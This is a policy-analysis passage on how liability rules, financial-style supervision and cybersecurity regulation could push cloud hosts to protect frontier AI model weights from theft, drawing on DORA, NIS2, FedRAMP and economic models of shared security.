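The four hosts are almost equally careful when they expect to get caught, because the threat to their other business outweighs everything else. They differ much more when most thefts go untraced. The host with a competing model and no stake in the developer then spends nothing on protection, because it is certain to gain from the developer's setback and unlikely to be punished.

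SpaceX probably has a stronger incentive to protect Anthropic's models than the last row of the table suggests. Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue and will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice, so it could leave over a suspicion that would not hold up in court. With the table's numbers, a host in SpaceX's position starts to spend on protection once the chance of tracing a theft exceeds about 22%.

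## Making software and cloud vendors liable

A host that owns no shares in a developer and has a low liability cap may lose little if the developer's model is stolen. A legislature could change this by making the host liable regardless of its contract, at least for thefts that somebody discovers and traces. This would be a large change in the United States. Nearly all software licenses protect the vendor from liability, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. Bloomberg Law's *Software Maker Liability Is Elusive Target of US Cyber Plan* (2023) adds that victims of a data breach usually sue the company that held their information, not its suppliers.

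### The cheapest avoider

Many lawyers and economists think the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. If a factory can prevent a leak with a $100 valve and its neighbors can protect themselves only with $1,000 filters, making the factory pay for the damage will lead it to buy the valve.

The principle applies clearly to model weights when a thief has to get through both the host's protection and the developer's. With the costs and probabilities from the earlier example, such a thief would succeed 1% of the time if neither company spent anything. Spending 2.3 on either layer reduces this to the ideal 0.1%, so the law can put the whole loss on the company that can do the work more cheaply.

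When a thief can get in through either layer, both companies have to act, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. Each should spend 4.6, but if the law makes the host repay the developer's whole loss after every theft, the host will spend 4.6 and the developer nothing, as with the full refunds that Lee and colleagues studied. The joint cost is then about 106, as high as when a contract capped the host's liability at 10.

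Applying the principle to each layer separately works better. If the host pays the full loss when its layer fails, and the developer bears the loss when its own layer fails, both layers reach the ideal 0.1%. But a court can do this only if it can find out how the thief got in, which is hard when each company has half the logs.

### Rules for dividing a loss

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from its product even if it was careful, though the victim usually has to prove that the product was defective. Under negligence, it pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A host that left a known flaw unpatched for a year could lose under either rule, while one whose machines had a flaw that nobody knew about could lose only under strict liability.

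The victim may have been careless too. Under contributory negligence, a defense in older American law, such a victim often received nothing. Most states now use comparative fault, which reduces the payment by the victim's share of the blame.

Joint and several liability applies when more than one company caused the same harm. The victim can collect the whole amount from any of them, and the company that pays then has to recover the others' shares from them.

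These rules belong to tort law, under which one party sues another. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that people also use "liability" for regulation, where an agency can penalize a company without waiting for a victim to sue.

A developer could also struggle to sue its host in tort, because American courts often reject negligence claims between companies that have a contract if the loss is purely financial, and copying a file causes little other damage. A new law might therefore have to create a right to sue as well as override the liability cap.

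### The American proposal of 2023

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators and outside experts, recommended making software companies liable for major failures. The Record reported that by late 2024 the government had adopted about 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not the one on liability.

The Biden administration took up the idea in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (March 2023). It wanted Congress to stop vendors with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" and to set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbor, or protection from liability. The government would base the safe harbor's conditions on current best practices, such as a secure-development framework from the standards agency NIST. NYU's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023)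 describes the plan as putting the cost of flaws on the party best placed to avoid them.

The proposal covered services as well as products, so it might have applied to cloud providers, but it might have done little for a frontier developer. A vendor that accepts liability up to 12 months' fees, as AWS does, hasn't fully disclaimed liability. A neocloud could also argue that it has no market power over a customer like OpenAI. NIST's framework is about writing software, so a host might have qualified for the safe harbor without screening its technicians well.

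Congress passed no such law. The main difficulty was setting a standard of care. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, told The Record that people disagreed about how to define reasonably secure software. Officials also hadn't decided whether to rely on lawsuits or a regulator. Congress might have had to classify software as a product before anyone could bring product-liability claims. The industry strongly opposed far-reaching proposals.

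The work was also slow. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2024), part of the White House, held a symposium with law professors a year after the strategy came out. It planned to keep consulting until March 2025, two months after the administration's term ended. The outgoing director, Harry Coker, left his successors several options. According to Federal News Network's *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*, he had learned that some companies want their suppliers to be liable because customers blame them when a supplier's software fails. Customers could likewise blame frontier developers for failures in their suppliers' software.

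### Attestations for federal suppliers

As a large customer, the US government can also put pressure on vendors. Under a 2021 order, federal agencies had to collect signed forms about how their software suppliers developed their software. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered suppliers to also send supporting evidence to the cybersecurity agency CISA. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that CISA would have checked the forms and that the national cyber director could have referred failures to the attorney general.

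President Trump removed these additions in June 2025 with the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies still had to collect the forms until January 2026, when the White House budget director made them optional. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) argued that the old rules put compliance ahead of security and neglected insecure hardware.

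| Biden-era policy | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| Agencies must collect signed forms from software suppliers | Kept in June 2025, made optional in January 2026 |
| Suppliers must send evidence to CISA for checking | Withdrew in June 2025 |
| NIST must improve its guidance on secure software | Kept, with new deadlines |
| Guidelines on how cloud providers manage login tokens and encryption keys | Kept |
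| Cloud providers must verify who their customers are | Left out of the March 2026 strategy |
| A liability law with a safe harbor | Left out of the March 2026 strategy |

The guidelines on tokens and keys could help developers, since the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service involved a stolen signing key. The loss of the forms probably matters less. *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) notes that the forms called for suppliers to encrypt sensitive data only "to the extent practicable." Dempsey would have vendors promise that their products don't contain specific common flaws, such as default passwords. A vendor would be liable if the government bought software with such a flaw and a readily available technique could have eliminated it.

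Vought's complaint about hardware is reasonable from a developer's point of view, because firmware and network cards are among the hardest parts of a host's system to check. The memo also lets agencies demand a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Its advice for cloud platforms is to request a list of what is running in production. A developer could require the same list in its contract with a host.

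The current policy is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March. It mentions liability once, in a promise to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry." Here, "address" could easily mean "reduce." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) concludes that the strategy avoids discussing increased liability for US companies. The strategy also promises to secure AI data centers but doesn't specify who has to do what.

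### Europe's two laws

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which became law in late 2024 and which member states have to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. Teplinsky (2025), in *Dancing on the Third Rail*, a briefing on software liability, summarizes it as strict liability with a broad definition of a product. The definition includes software, even when customers use it through the cloud, but is a much poorer fit for a service that only rents out machines. Vendors can't use a contract to escape liability under the directive, and when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them.

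None of this would help Anthropic or OpenAI much after a theft, because only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for injuries, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A company's model weights are professional data, and copying them neither destroys nor corrupts them. A developer's largest loss, its lost profits, isn't covered either.

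The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The act covers a cloud service only if a product depends on it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service. Most other cloud services come under a separate law on network security. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money doesn't go to victims.

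A developer could still benefit indirectly, because the act requires manufacturers to provide fixes like NVIDIA's for its container software. But the act doesn't require a host to install them.

### Why full liability can be inefficient

In *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, Lam (2015) found that making a vendor pay for all the damage does not lead it to take the right amount of care when it has two ways of improving security and its customers can also protect themselves. Varian's work on system reliability, in contrast, supports putting all the liability on the party best able to manage the risk.

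In the model, a single software vendor can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding flaws before attackers do. If it finds a flaw, it can warn its customers. Experts among them can then take precautions at some cost, while laymen can't. In simplified form, the vendor and society as a whole face these costs:

vendor's cost = A + F + p·(V + λ·C)

society's cost = A + F + p·(V + C) + K

Here A is the vendor's spending on prevention, F is its spending on finding flaws, and p is the probability of an attack. V is the damage to the vendor, C is the damage to its customers, and K is the cost of the customers' precautions. The vendor's share of liability is λ. Under full liability, λ is 1 and the two costs differ only by K, which the vendor ignores.

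Suppose a host can find a flaw early by spending 30. The developer would interrupt a training run to install the fix, which would cost it 80 and reduce the expected loss by 100. The two companies together would gain only 20 from the early discovery, less than the 30 spent on it. A host that is liable for the whole loss would still spend the 30, because it would save 100. If it were liable for only 20% of the loss, it would save 20, the same as the joint gain, and would not spend the 30.

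Lam shows that when a vendor with full liability pays it as a fine to the government, the vendor spends too much on finding flaws and, because it expects to find them, too little on preventing attacks. If the vendor compensates its customers instead, they have no reason to take precautions. Finding flaws early then does less good, so the vendor spends too little on finding them and too much on prevention.

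The proposed solution combines a mandatory standard for prevention with partial liability. With the standard and fines for damage in place, the vendor spends too much on finding flaws if it is fully liable and too little if it isn't liable at all, so some share of liability in between must lead it to spend the right amount. This holds even if everyone can observe everyone else's effort, so inspections and hardware attestation wouldn't remove the case for partial liability.

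Lam also notes that full liability would work if it covered the customers' precautions, but that their time and effort are hard to measure. Measuring them may be easier for frontier AI, because a developer knows how many chip-hours it loses when it stops a run. A contract could make the host pay for those hours whenever it forces an urgent restart.

The model leaves out attackers who choose their targets, and it assumes that the regulator knows the ideal standard. Both are serious weaknesses when applying the model to state attacks, so the result is more useful as an argument against full liability than for setting the right percentage.

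### Liability to depositors instead of banks

*Cyber Security and Cloud Outsourcing of Payments* (Ciet and Verdier, 2022) studies a problem closer to cloud hosting. In its model, two competing banks decide whether to move their payment systems to a shared cloud provider. If both do, their depositors can pay one another through the same app, but a breach at the provider can harm both banks. The banks and the provider all invest in security. Some depositors choose their bank partly by how secure it is, and others ignore the risk.

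The provider can also hide some incidents to avoid paying for them. This makes the losses larger, because banks and depositors respond late or never claim compensation. Banks suffer from the extra damage, but they don't have to compensate their depositors if nobody discovers the incident.

Ciet and Verdier found that making the provider liable to depositors improves security more than making it liable to the banks. A likely reason is that neither the banks nor the provider otherwise takes full account of what careless depositors lose. If the provider compensates the banks instead, their losses fall, and they may have less reason to invest in security themselves.

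For model weights, the developer corresponds to the banks, and people later harmed by a stolen model correspond to the depositors. A host that had to pay those victims would have more reason to prevent a theft, while the developer would still bear its own loss and so stay careful. The victims would be the outsider in Holmstrom's theorem. The comparison is imperfect because depositors can usually show what a breach cost them, while a hospital may never learn that its attackers used a stolen model. The provider in the economic model also hides incidents, and greater liability gives a host more reason to do so.

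### Objections to liability

The software trade group BSA told The Record that companies worried about liability would have less time for "higher-value activities." Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, replied that carmakers have survived regulation and lawsuits. BSA also argues that customers can already negotiate security terms, but outside experts answered that few customers have enough power or knowledge to do so. OpenAI evidently has both, since it got CoreWeave to accept liability that AWS's standard terms exclude. The case for a law is therefore stronger for small developers and for outsiders who never see the contract.

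The objection that courts can't calculate the damages from an attack by a state is harder to answer. A judge would have to decide what a model was worth and whether a reasonable host would have stopped a foreign intelligence service. A law could spare courts the calculation by listing specific precautions and setting a fixed penalty for neglecting them. Critics also think it unfair to punish a company for a crime that exploited its mistake, but American courts already sometimes hold landlords who ignored broken locks liable for burglaries and assaults.

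Such a list could make even state attacks harder. Dempsey cites a Google estimate that 75% of the flaws used in attacks before a fix existed were memory-safety errors, which some newer programming languages largely prevent. Google put 1.5 million lines of one such language, Rust, into a version of Android and found no memory-safety errors in them. Dempsey reported in early 2025 that researchers at Google and Apple considered it impractical to rewrite their old code, but AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so that judgment may be out of date. Safer languages would not protect against insiders, such as a technician who has been bribed.

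Liability would also raise prices. In the earlier example, only the large developer could afford the increase, so a law might let small customers choose a cheaper contract with less protection.

Liability might also hurt developers by driving some small hosts out of the market. If neoclouds stopped hosting frontier models, Anthropic would depend even more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it. Supporters of liability could reply that a host that can't protect frontier weights shouldn't have them. But a small host might instead stay and take the risk, since it can't lose more than it owns. Mandatory security standards would improve such a host's security more than a larger liability it could never pay.

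Finally, developers might become careless if their hosts had to compensate them. This is a good argument against full compensation, as Lam's model confirms. It doesn't apply to fines, and comparative fault weakens it because the developer would still bear part of the loss.

### A theft that needed two flaws

Suppose a state attacker steals an engineer's password and uses it to open the developer's checkpoint store, which the developer hadn't protected with a second login step. The host's network equipment is meant to block large transfers, but the attacker uses a flaw in the equipment to switch off the block. The developer loses 1,000 from the theft, which either a second login step or equipment without the flaw would have prevented.

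In one version of the case, the host had known about the flaw for four months without patching it, and a court assigns the host 60% of the blame. In the other, only the attacker knew about the flaw, and the host had met every standard. The table assumes that the developer can sue for financial losses and that a contract limits the payment only in the first row.

| Rule | Host pays if it neglected a known flaw | Host pays if the flaw was unknown |
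|---|---|---|
| Contract with a cap of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strict liability, unless the developer was negligent | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, ignoring the developer's mistake | 1,000 | 0 |
| Negligence with comparative fault | 600 | 0 |
| A standard plus 50% liability | 500, plus any penalty for missing the standard | 500 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 0 | 0 |

In simple models, the third rule works well because each side takes proper care when it expects the other to. It closely resembles Hui and colleagues' contract that sets a standard of care for the client. The rule looks useless in this case because the developer was careless, and in practice a frontier developer has so many employees and systems that a host's lawyers could usually find some mistake.

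Comparative fault is probably the fairest rule when the host neglected a known flaw. But state attackers often use flaws that nobody else knows about, and then the developer recovers nothing under any rule based on negligence. Only strict liability or a fixed share of the loss would give the host a reason to do more than the standard requires. A fixed share has the advantage of leaving the developer with a large loss of its own, so the developer would still have a good reason to require the second login step.

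Joint and several liability matters when an outsider sues, because it lets the outsider collect the full loss from either company. Suppose the attacker uses the stolen model against a hospital, which loses 200 and proves its case against both companies. If the host is a neocloud that has gone bankrupt, the hospital can collect the full 200 from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, the hospital would get only the developer's 80. The rule would therefore give a developer a reason to check a host's finances as well as its security before sending it the weights.

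## Supervising cloud providers directly, as finance does

Liability gives a host a reason to be careful only if somebody discovers a theft and traces it. A government inspector can find a badly guarded server room before anything is stolen. Financial regulators have begun to supervise cloud providers directly because banks, like AI developers, depend on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators' rules are the closest working model for supervising the hosts of frontier AI, though they are mainly meant to prevent outages.

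### Why regulators stopped relying on banks

Regulators used to supervise banks and expect each bank to check its own suppliers. This works badly when many banks share a few suppliers. Suppose 200 banks run their payments on the same cloud, and each correctly judges that it could survive a day without that cloud. The economy might still not cope if payments stopped at all 200 on the same day. No bank could see this danger from its own contracts, but it worried EU regulators, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

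Most banks also have little power over a large cloud provider. The preamble to the EU's law (EUR-Lex) notes that financial firms often struggle to negotiate terms that satisfy their regulators, or to use the audit rights already in their contracts. *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* (Liber, 2026) adds that customers of online software often can't see much of a provider's security controls.

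Anthropic and OpenAI have far more bargaining power than a typical bank, but, like banks, they each have incomplete information about the security of a provider they share. For example, Anthropic doesn't know what OpenAI's testers found at CoreWeave, although one flaw in CoreWeave's machines could expose both companies' models.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets the EU's three financial authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) jointly designate certain technology suppliers as critical and supervise them directly. The authorities consider how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important the firms that depend on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Under the detailed rules, which Springlex (2024) reproduces,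 the authorities judge ease of replacement from the number of competing suppliers and the cost of moving data to one of them.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that, for the first selection, the authorities collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep. They named 19 companies in November 2025. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* lists AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Equinix, which mainly leases data-center space, among the 19. Two of Anthropic's five main hosts, CoreWeave and SpaceX, aren't on the list, so the EU supervises the other three in this way.

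One of the three authorities becomes each company's lead overseer. It can demand documents, open investigations and inspect buildings, and the companies pay fees to fund this work. It then recommends improvements, such as faster patching or limits on subcontracting. A company has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publish the refusal if it finds the explanation unconvincing.

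The overseer can also impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, according to Springlex (2022). For a company with $100 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total. But Legiscope, a compliance site, notes that the penalty is for refusing to provide information, admit inspectors or report on follow-up, so a company that did all three but ignored every recommendation wouldn't owe anything.

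As a last resort, national supervisors can take a stronger measure and make banks suspend their use of a service until the provider deals with the problem, or even end their contracts. This threat isn't very credible against the largest providers, which regulators named as critical partly because banks can't easily leave them.

DORA also has limited reach outside Europe. A foreign company must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being named, which makes penalties easier to collect, but inspectors can visit its sites abroad only if the company consents and the other country's authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts that these rules will give the EU much control over American cloud providers.

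### The British and American rules

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury chooses which companies to place under direct supervision, and the law calls them critical third parties. In July 2026 it named the first four, the British or European units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them together. The companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Tech Monitor). They must also follow six broad rules similar to those for financial firms (Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*).

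The United States has had a similar power for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. They don't have to designate the company first. Congress was thinking of tasks like sorting checks, but the regulators apply the act to cloud computing too.

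The Wall Street Journal reported on one such visit in 2019. Federal Reserve examiners went to an Amazon site in Virginia, where the company let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away. Amazon was reasonably concerned about keeping its customers' data secret, but examiners who can't keep documents will have trouble comparing them with what they find on the next visit.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
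|---|---|---|---|
| Law | DORA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 | Bank Service Company Act 1962 |
| Who chooses the companies | Three financial authorities | Treasury | Nobody; the act applies to anyone who performs covered services |
| Companies named | 19 | 4 | None |
| Strongest measure | Making banks suspend the service | Barring the company from supplying financial firms | Orders, mostly to the banks |
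| Who answers for the bank's risk | The bank | The bank | The bank |

### What supervisors found in 2026

Very little is public about what the first inspections found. The EU authorities had set up examination teams by the end of 2025 and prepared plans for 2026, according to a May alert from PwC Legal (2026). In July, PwC Legal reported that the authorities hadn't yet taken enforcement action against any of the 19 companies. British supervision is less than five months old. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether direct supervision makes a cloud provider more secure.

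The EU's first yearly report on technology incidents in finance is more informative, although banks and other financial firms supplied the data. They reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025 (Pillsbury). About 29% of them began with a failure at an outside supplier and about 51% were system failures, according to Chambers. Only 10% involved cybersecurity (ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*). These numbers support the regulators' concern about shared suppliers, but they are weak evidence about secret theft, because a successful spy would leave no incident to report.

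On July 31, the authorities published a statement on how financial firms should handle the risks of frontier models (summarized in Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, 2026). They had also started asking some of the 19 companies how they assess and reduce those risks, according to Pinsent Masons, and will use the answers to plan further supervision (Linklaters). They were mostly concerned about attackers using AI against banks, rather than theft of the models.

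Patching is a weakness in finance too. Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reports calls in December for the authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Denis Beau of the French central bank told a Paris conference that month that outside suppliers were directly or indirectly involved in 60% of the serious incidents reported in France, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). The První zprávy article also mentions outages at Google Cloud in October and Microsoft in November, which a year of supervision evidently didn't prevent.

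### Resilience and confidentiality

Resilience means keeping a service running or restoring it quickly, while confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who shouldn't have them. A host can do well at one and badly at the other. If a thief copies Claude's weights from Amazon's machines, banks that use Claude will keep getting answers, and a supervisor who measures only downtime won't detect the theft.

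Preventing outages and protecting model weights sometimes require opposite measures. In November, the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms arrange backups across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. That is good advice for a bank worried about outages, but a developer that followed it would have copies of its weights in more buildings, all of which would need to be secured.

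Suppose each host is out of service 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of letting a thief copy the weights. If outages at different hosts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a second host cuts the time when both are down to about 30 seconds a year. But the probabilities of theft add up, so a second host doubles the chance of a theft to 0.4%, and five hosts raise it to about 1%. A supervisor who told Anthropic to spread its models over more hosts would therefore make its service more reliable but also make theft of its weights more likely.

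The finance rules also cover confidentiality. DORA's overseers assess the physical security of data centers and how well a provider protects the confidentiality of data, and British providers have to report incidents that seriously threaten the confidentiality of financial firms' data. An inspector who makes AWS screen its technicians better for the sake of banks may well protect Claude too, if the same technicians look after both.

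That benefit is accidental, and it covers only the services that banks use. The UK government says its supervision covers only systemic services to the financial sector, not a provider's wider operations. DORA requires overseers to preserve the confidentiality and security of a provider's other customers, which gives the provider a good argument for keeping inspectors out of a cluster that only Anthropic uses. The American rule on reporting incidents is narrower still. Since 2022, it has required a bank's service provider to notify the bank of incidents that disrupt or degrade a service for four hours or more, or are likely to, so it may not cover the copying of a model file.

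### What general cybersecurity rules add

Other rules cover cloud providers regardless of whether they serve banks. The most important in Europe is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets security duties for companies in essential sectors, including cloud and data-center providers. It clearly covers confidentiality. Its detailed rules for cloud providers include controls on physical access and background checks where feasible. They also require providers to report malicious breaches of customers' data, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

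NIS2 would therefore require Amazon to report a theft of Claude's weights from a data center in Ireland. It wouldn't necessarily require Amazon to tell Anthropic, because the duty to notify customers covers incidents that are likely to harm the provision of the service, which a theft might not do. The directive also holds a company that hosts frontier models to the same general standard as one that hosts shopping websites, except that security measures must be proportionate to the risk. An authority could argue that proportionality requires much stricter protection for weights, but it would have to work out the details itself.

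The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, is better on notification because it would make hosts warn customers whom an incident is likely to harm. It would also extend existing rules on cloud providers to larger data centers, and let a minister order companies to take specific measures when national security is at risk. The minister could in principle use that power to require shielding or more guards at a British site that holds frontier weights.

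The American program FedRAMP sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. The provider hires independent assessors to check the service against a long list of controls, including access, encryption and staff screening. The strictest civilian level is demanding, and confidentiality is one of its main aims. But FedRAMP approves particular services rather than whole companies, so a provider can have approval for the cloud region that serves the government but not for a nearby training cluster.

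Officials who approve a cloud service can also miss who does the work. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check the engineers' work. Microsoft soon stopped the practice. The department's cloud rules are stricter than FedRAMP's, and China presumably wanted its data at least as much as it would want an AI developer's weights.

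| Rules | Hosts they bind | Must the host tell the developer about a theft? | Effect on a training cluster in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud and data-center companies serving the EU | Probably only if it harms the service | Little or none |
| UK bill | Cloud providers and larger data centers | Yes, if the developer is likely to suffer | Little or none |
| FedRAMP | Sellers to US agencies | No, unless the contract requires it | None, unless an agency uses the same service |

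The last column matters most, because American companies do much of their frontier training in the United States. The strongest general duties are European, and the American rules with the most detailed controls apply only when the government is the customer.

### Which hosts an AI supervisor would choose

For some years, researchers have proposed supervising the companies that host frontier AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that governments should make computing providers responsible for securing AI infrastructure, and also use them to keep records of large customers and check that developers follow the rules. Checking on developers could conflict with securing the infrastructure, because a host that investigates a developer needs more access to its systems, whereas confidential computing protects weights by reducing the host's access.

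The closest official idea in 2026 concerns AI developers rather than their hosts. At the Paris conference on December 2, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria eventually, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The authorities have set no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list yet.

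If they joined, the same authorities would supervise a developer and several of its hosts. After a suspected theft from Amazon Bedrock, the authorities could ask both AWS and Anthropic for their logs and combine them into a trail that neither company could see alone. But the authorities' power would come from the companies' services to banks, so they could probably ask about the copy of Claude that serves a bank but not about a training cluster in Memphis.

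A supervisor for weights would need a different threshold from DORA's, based on what a host holds. DORA's criteria cover companies that are large and hard to replace, but a small host with one complete copy of a frontier model can leak the whole model just as Amazon can. The AI laws that bind developers already define frontier models, and a supervisor could cover every host that keeps usable weights of one. It could set lighter duties for hosts that hold only encrypted files and no keys, which would give hosts a reason to adopt that protection.

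The supervisor would first have to know where the weights are. It could require each developer to keep a register, modelled on DORA's, that lists every site holding a copy, who operates the site and who has the keys. Such a register would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so the supervisor would need to guard it almost as carefully as the developers guard the models.

It isn't clear who should run this supervision. In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers of the most capable models, while national authorities enforce NIS2 against the hosts. In the US, the cybersecurity agency CISA knows about infrastructure, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) already inspects private companies' facilities that hold classified information. DCSA may be a better model than any bank regulator because its purpose is to keep secrets from foreign states. It also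 checks whether foreigners own or control a company, which matters for data centers with foreign investors.

### Inspectors and clearances

This needn't take many inspectors. Suppose ten hosts keep frontier weights at ten sites each. If five people spend two weeks at every site once a year, the inspections take 1,000 person-weeks, the work of about 23 full-time inspectors. Preparation, follow-up and tests of the hosts' networks might triple that number. Fees charged to the supervised companies, as under DORA, could easily cover the expense, given that Anthropic alone has promised its hosts hundreds of billions of dollars.

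An AI supervisor would find it harder to recruit qualified inspectors than to pay them. Inspectors would have to recognize a tampered network card, an unmonitored management controller and a poorly screened contractor, and people with such skills can earn far more at a developer or a host. DORA's overseers partly solve this problem by borrowing specialists from national authorities. An AI supervisor could borrow them from intelligence agencies, which know best how states break into buildings. Hosts with foreign customers might object, because those agencies may want to read the customers' data.

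A supervisor may also be unable to share classified warnings with the companies that need to act on them. If an intelligence agency suspects that a foreign service has recruited a technician at a CoreWeave site, it can tell a cleared inspector, but the inspector may not be allowed to tell CoreWeave's managers or the developer. The supervisor would have to extend clearances to a few people at every developer and host, in addition to the two vetted people in the room that the SL5 Task Force's draft calls for. Bank supervisors rarely need to do this, because most of what can stop a payment system isn't secret.

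A supervisor would also need broader powers to impose penalties than DORA provides. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes about ten employees, or $2 million a year at $200,000 each. For a host with $10 billion in turnover, a penalty on DORA's scale could reach $50 million, which is enough to make the staffing worthwhile at a fair number of sites. But the supervisor would have to be able to impose it for leaving the room unstaffed, not only for refusing to let inspectors in.

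### Whether the developer stays fully responsible

Under both DORA and the British rules, a bank remains responsible for the risks from its suppliers, however closely regulators supervise those suppliers. There are good reasons to treat an AI developer the same way, because it decides which hosts get the weights, how many copies exist and who holds the keys, and regulators who inspect data centers can't make those choices for it.

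The DORA arrangement works partly because regulators supervise both the banks and their cloud providers. A lead overseer's recommendation to AWS also goes to the banks' supervisors, who can ask each bank what it is doing about the problem. The EU may be able to do something similar for AI, because the AI Act makes developers responsible for the security of their physical infrastructure. The AI Office could tell a developer that one of its hosts had failed an inspection and ask why the model's weights were still there. The US has no federal agency with a comparable duty toward both AI developers and their cloud providers.

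Holding the developer fully responsible seems unfair when the supervisor knows something the developer can't. If inspectors classify their findings about a host, the developer might keep its weights there in good faith. The supervisor should then at least have to tell the developer plainly whether the site is fit for frontier weights, even if it can't explain why. A developer that stayed after getting that answer could reasonably bear the consequences.

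The power to suspend a service would also need changes. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, and it would lose a large part of its computing capacity if a supervisor ordered it to leave those machines immediately. A supervisor would hesitate to give such an order, and SpaceX would know this. The supervisor could more easily forbid a host to receive any new model until it fixed a problem. The old models would stay exposed for a while, but their value declines, and losing the next contract would hurt the host.

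### Duplicate rules

Cloud providers already answer to financial authorities in several countries, to NIS2 regulators and to auditors for dozens of certificates. Another supervisor could add paperwork that leaves their security staff less time for patching. This would be a serious problem for a neocloud with a small security team.

Regulators created DORA's oversight partly to reduce duplication. One lead overseer inspects a company on behalf of every EU financial supervisor, and national authorities are supposed to rely on its work. In January 2026, British regulators signed an agreement with the EU authorities to cooperate on supervising the same companies (Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026)). Joint inspections could save even more work in AI, since Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave each host both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each developer now has to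 negotiate its own right to test or visit them.

A supervisor could also pass on warnings that the companies can't. CoreWeave's contract with Meta limits whom it may tell about an incident, and Anthropic may not want to tell Google, its competitor, when it is about to move a new model. Both could tell an agency that is legally bound to keep each company's secrets from the others.

### Responsibility that drifts to the regulator

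If inspectors approve a data center, the developer may stop checking it, and after a theft both companies will cite the approval in their defense. This would be another version of double moral hazard, with a third party, the regulator, that bears none of the loss. Regulators can write that developers keep full responsibility, as financial regulators have, but a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will probably count a recent government inspection in the developer's favor.

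The supervisor can reduce this effect by publishing what it checks and refusing to certify anything else. It can also issue only lists of faults and never give a passing grade. At many sites, developers do little checking for a supervisor to displace, so the risk is smaller than it looks. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, gives OpenAI no right to visit the buildings, at least in its main text.

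The regulator could also be hacked. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, disclosed that intruders had read sensitive emails about the condition of financial firms. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access for more than a year and that JPMorgan and BNY then cut back the information they sent the agency electronically. An agency with reports on the weak points of every building that holds frontier weights would be an even more attractive target. To limit that risk, inspectors might have to leave most of their detailed findings at the site. The risk also makes Amazon's caution in 2019 look more reasonable.

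### Hosts in other countries

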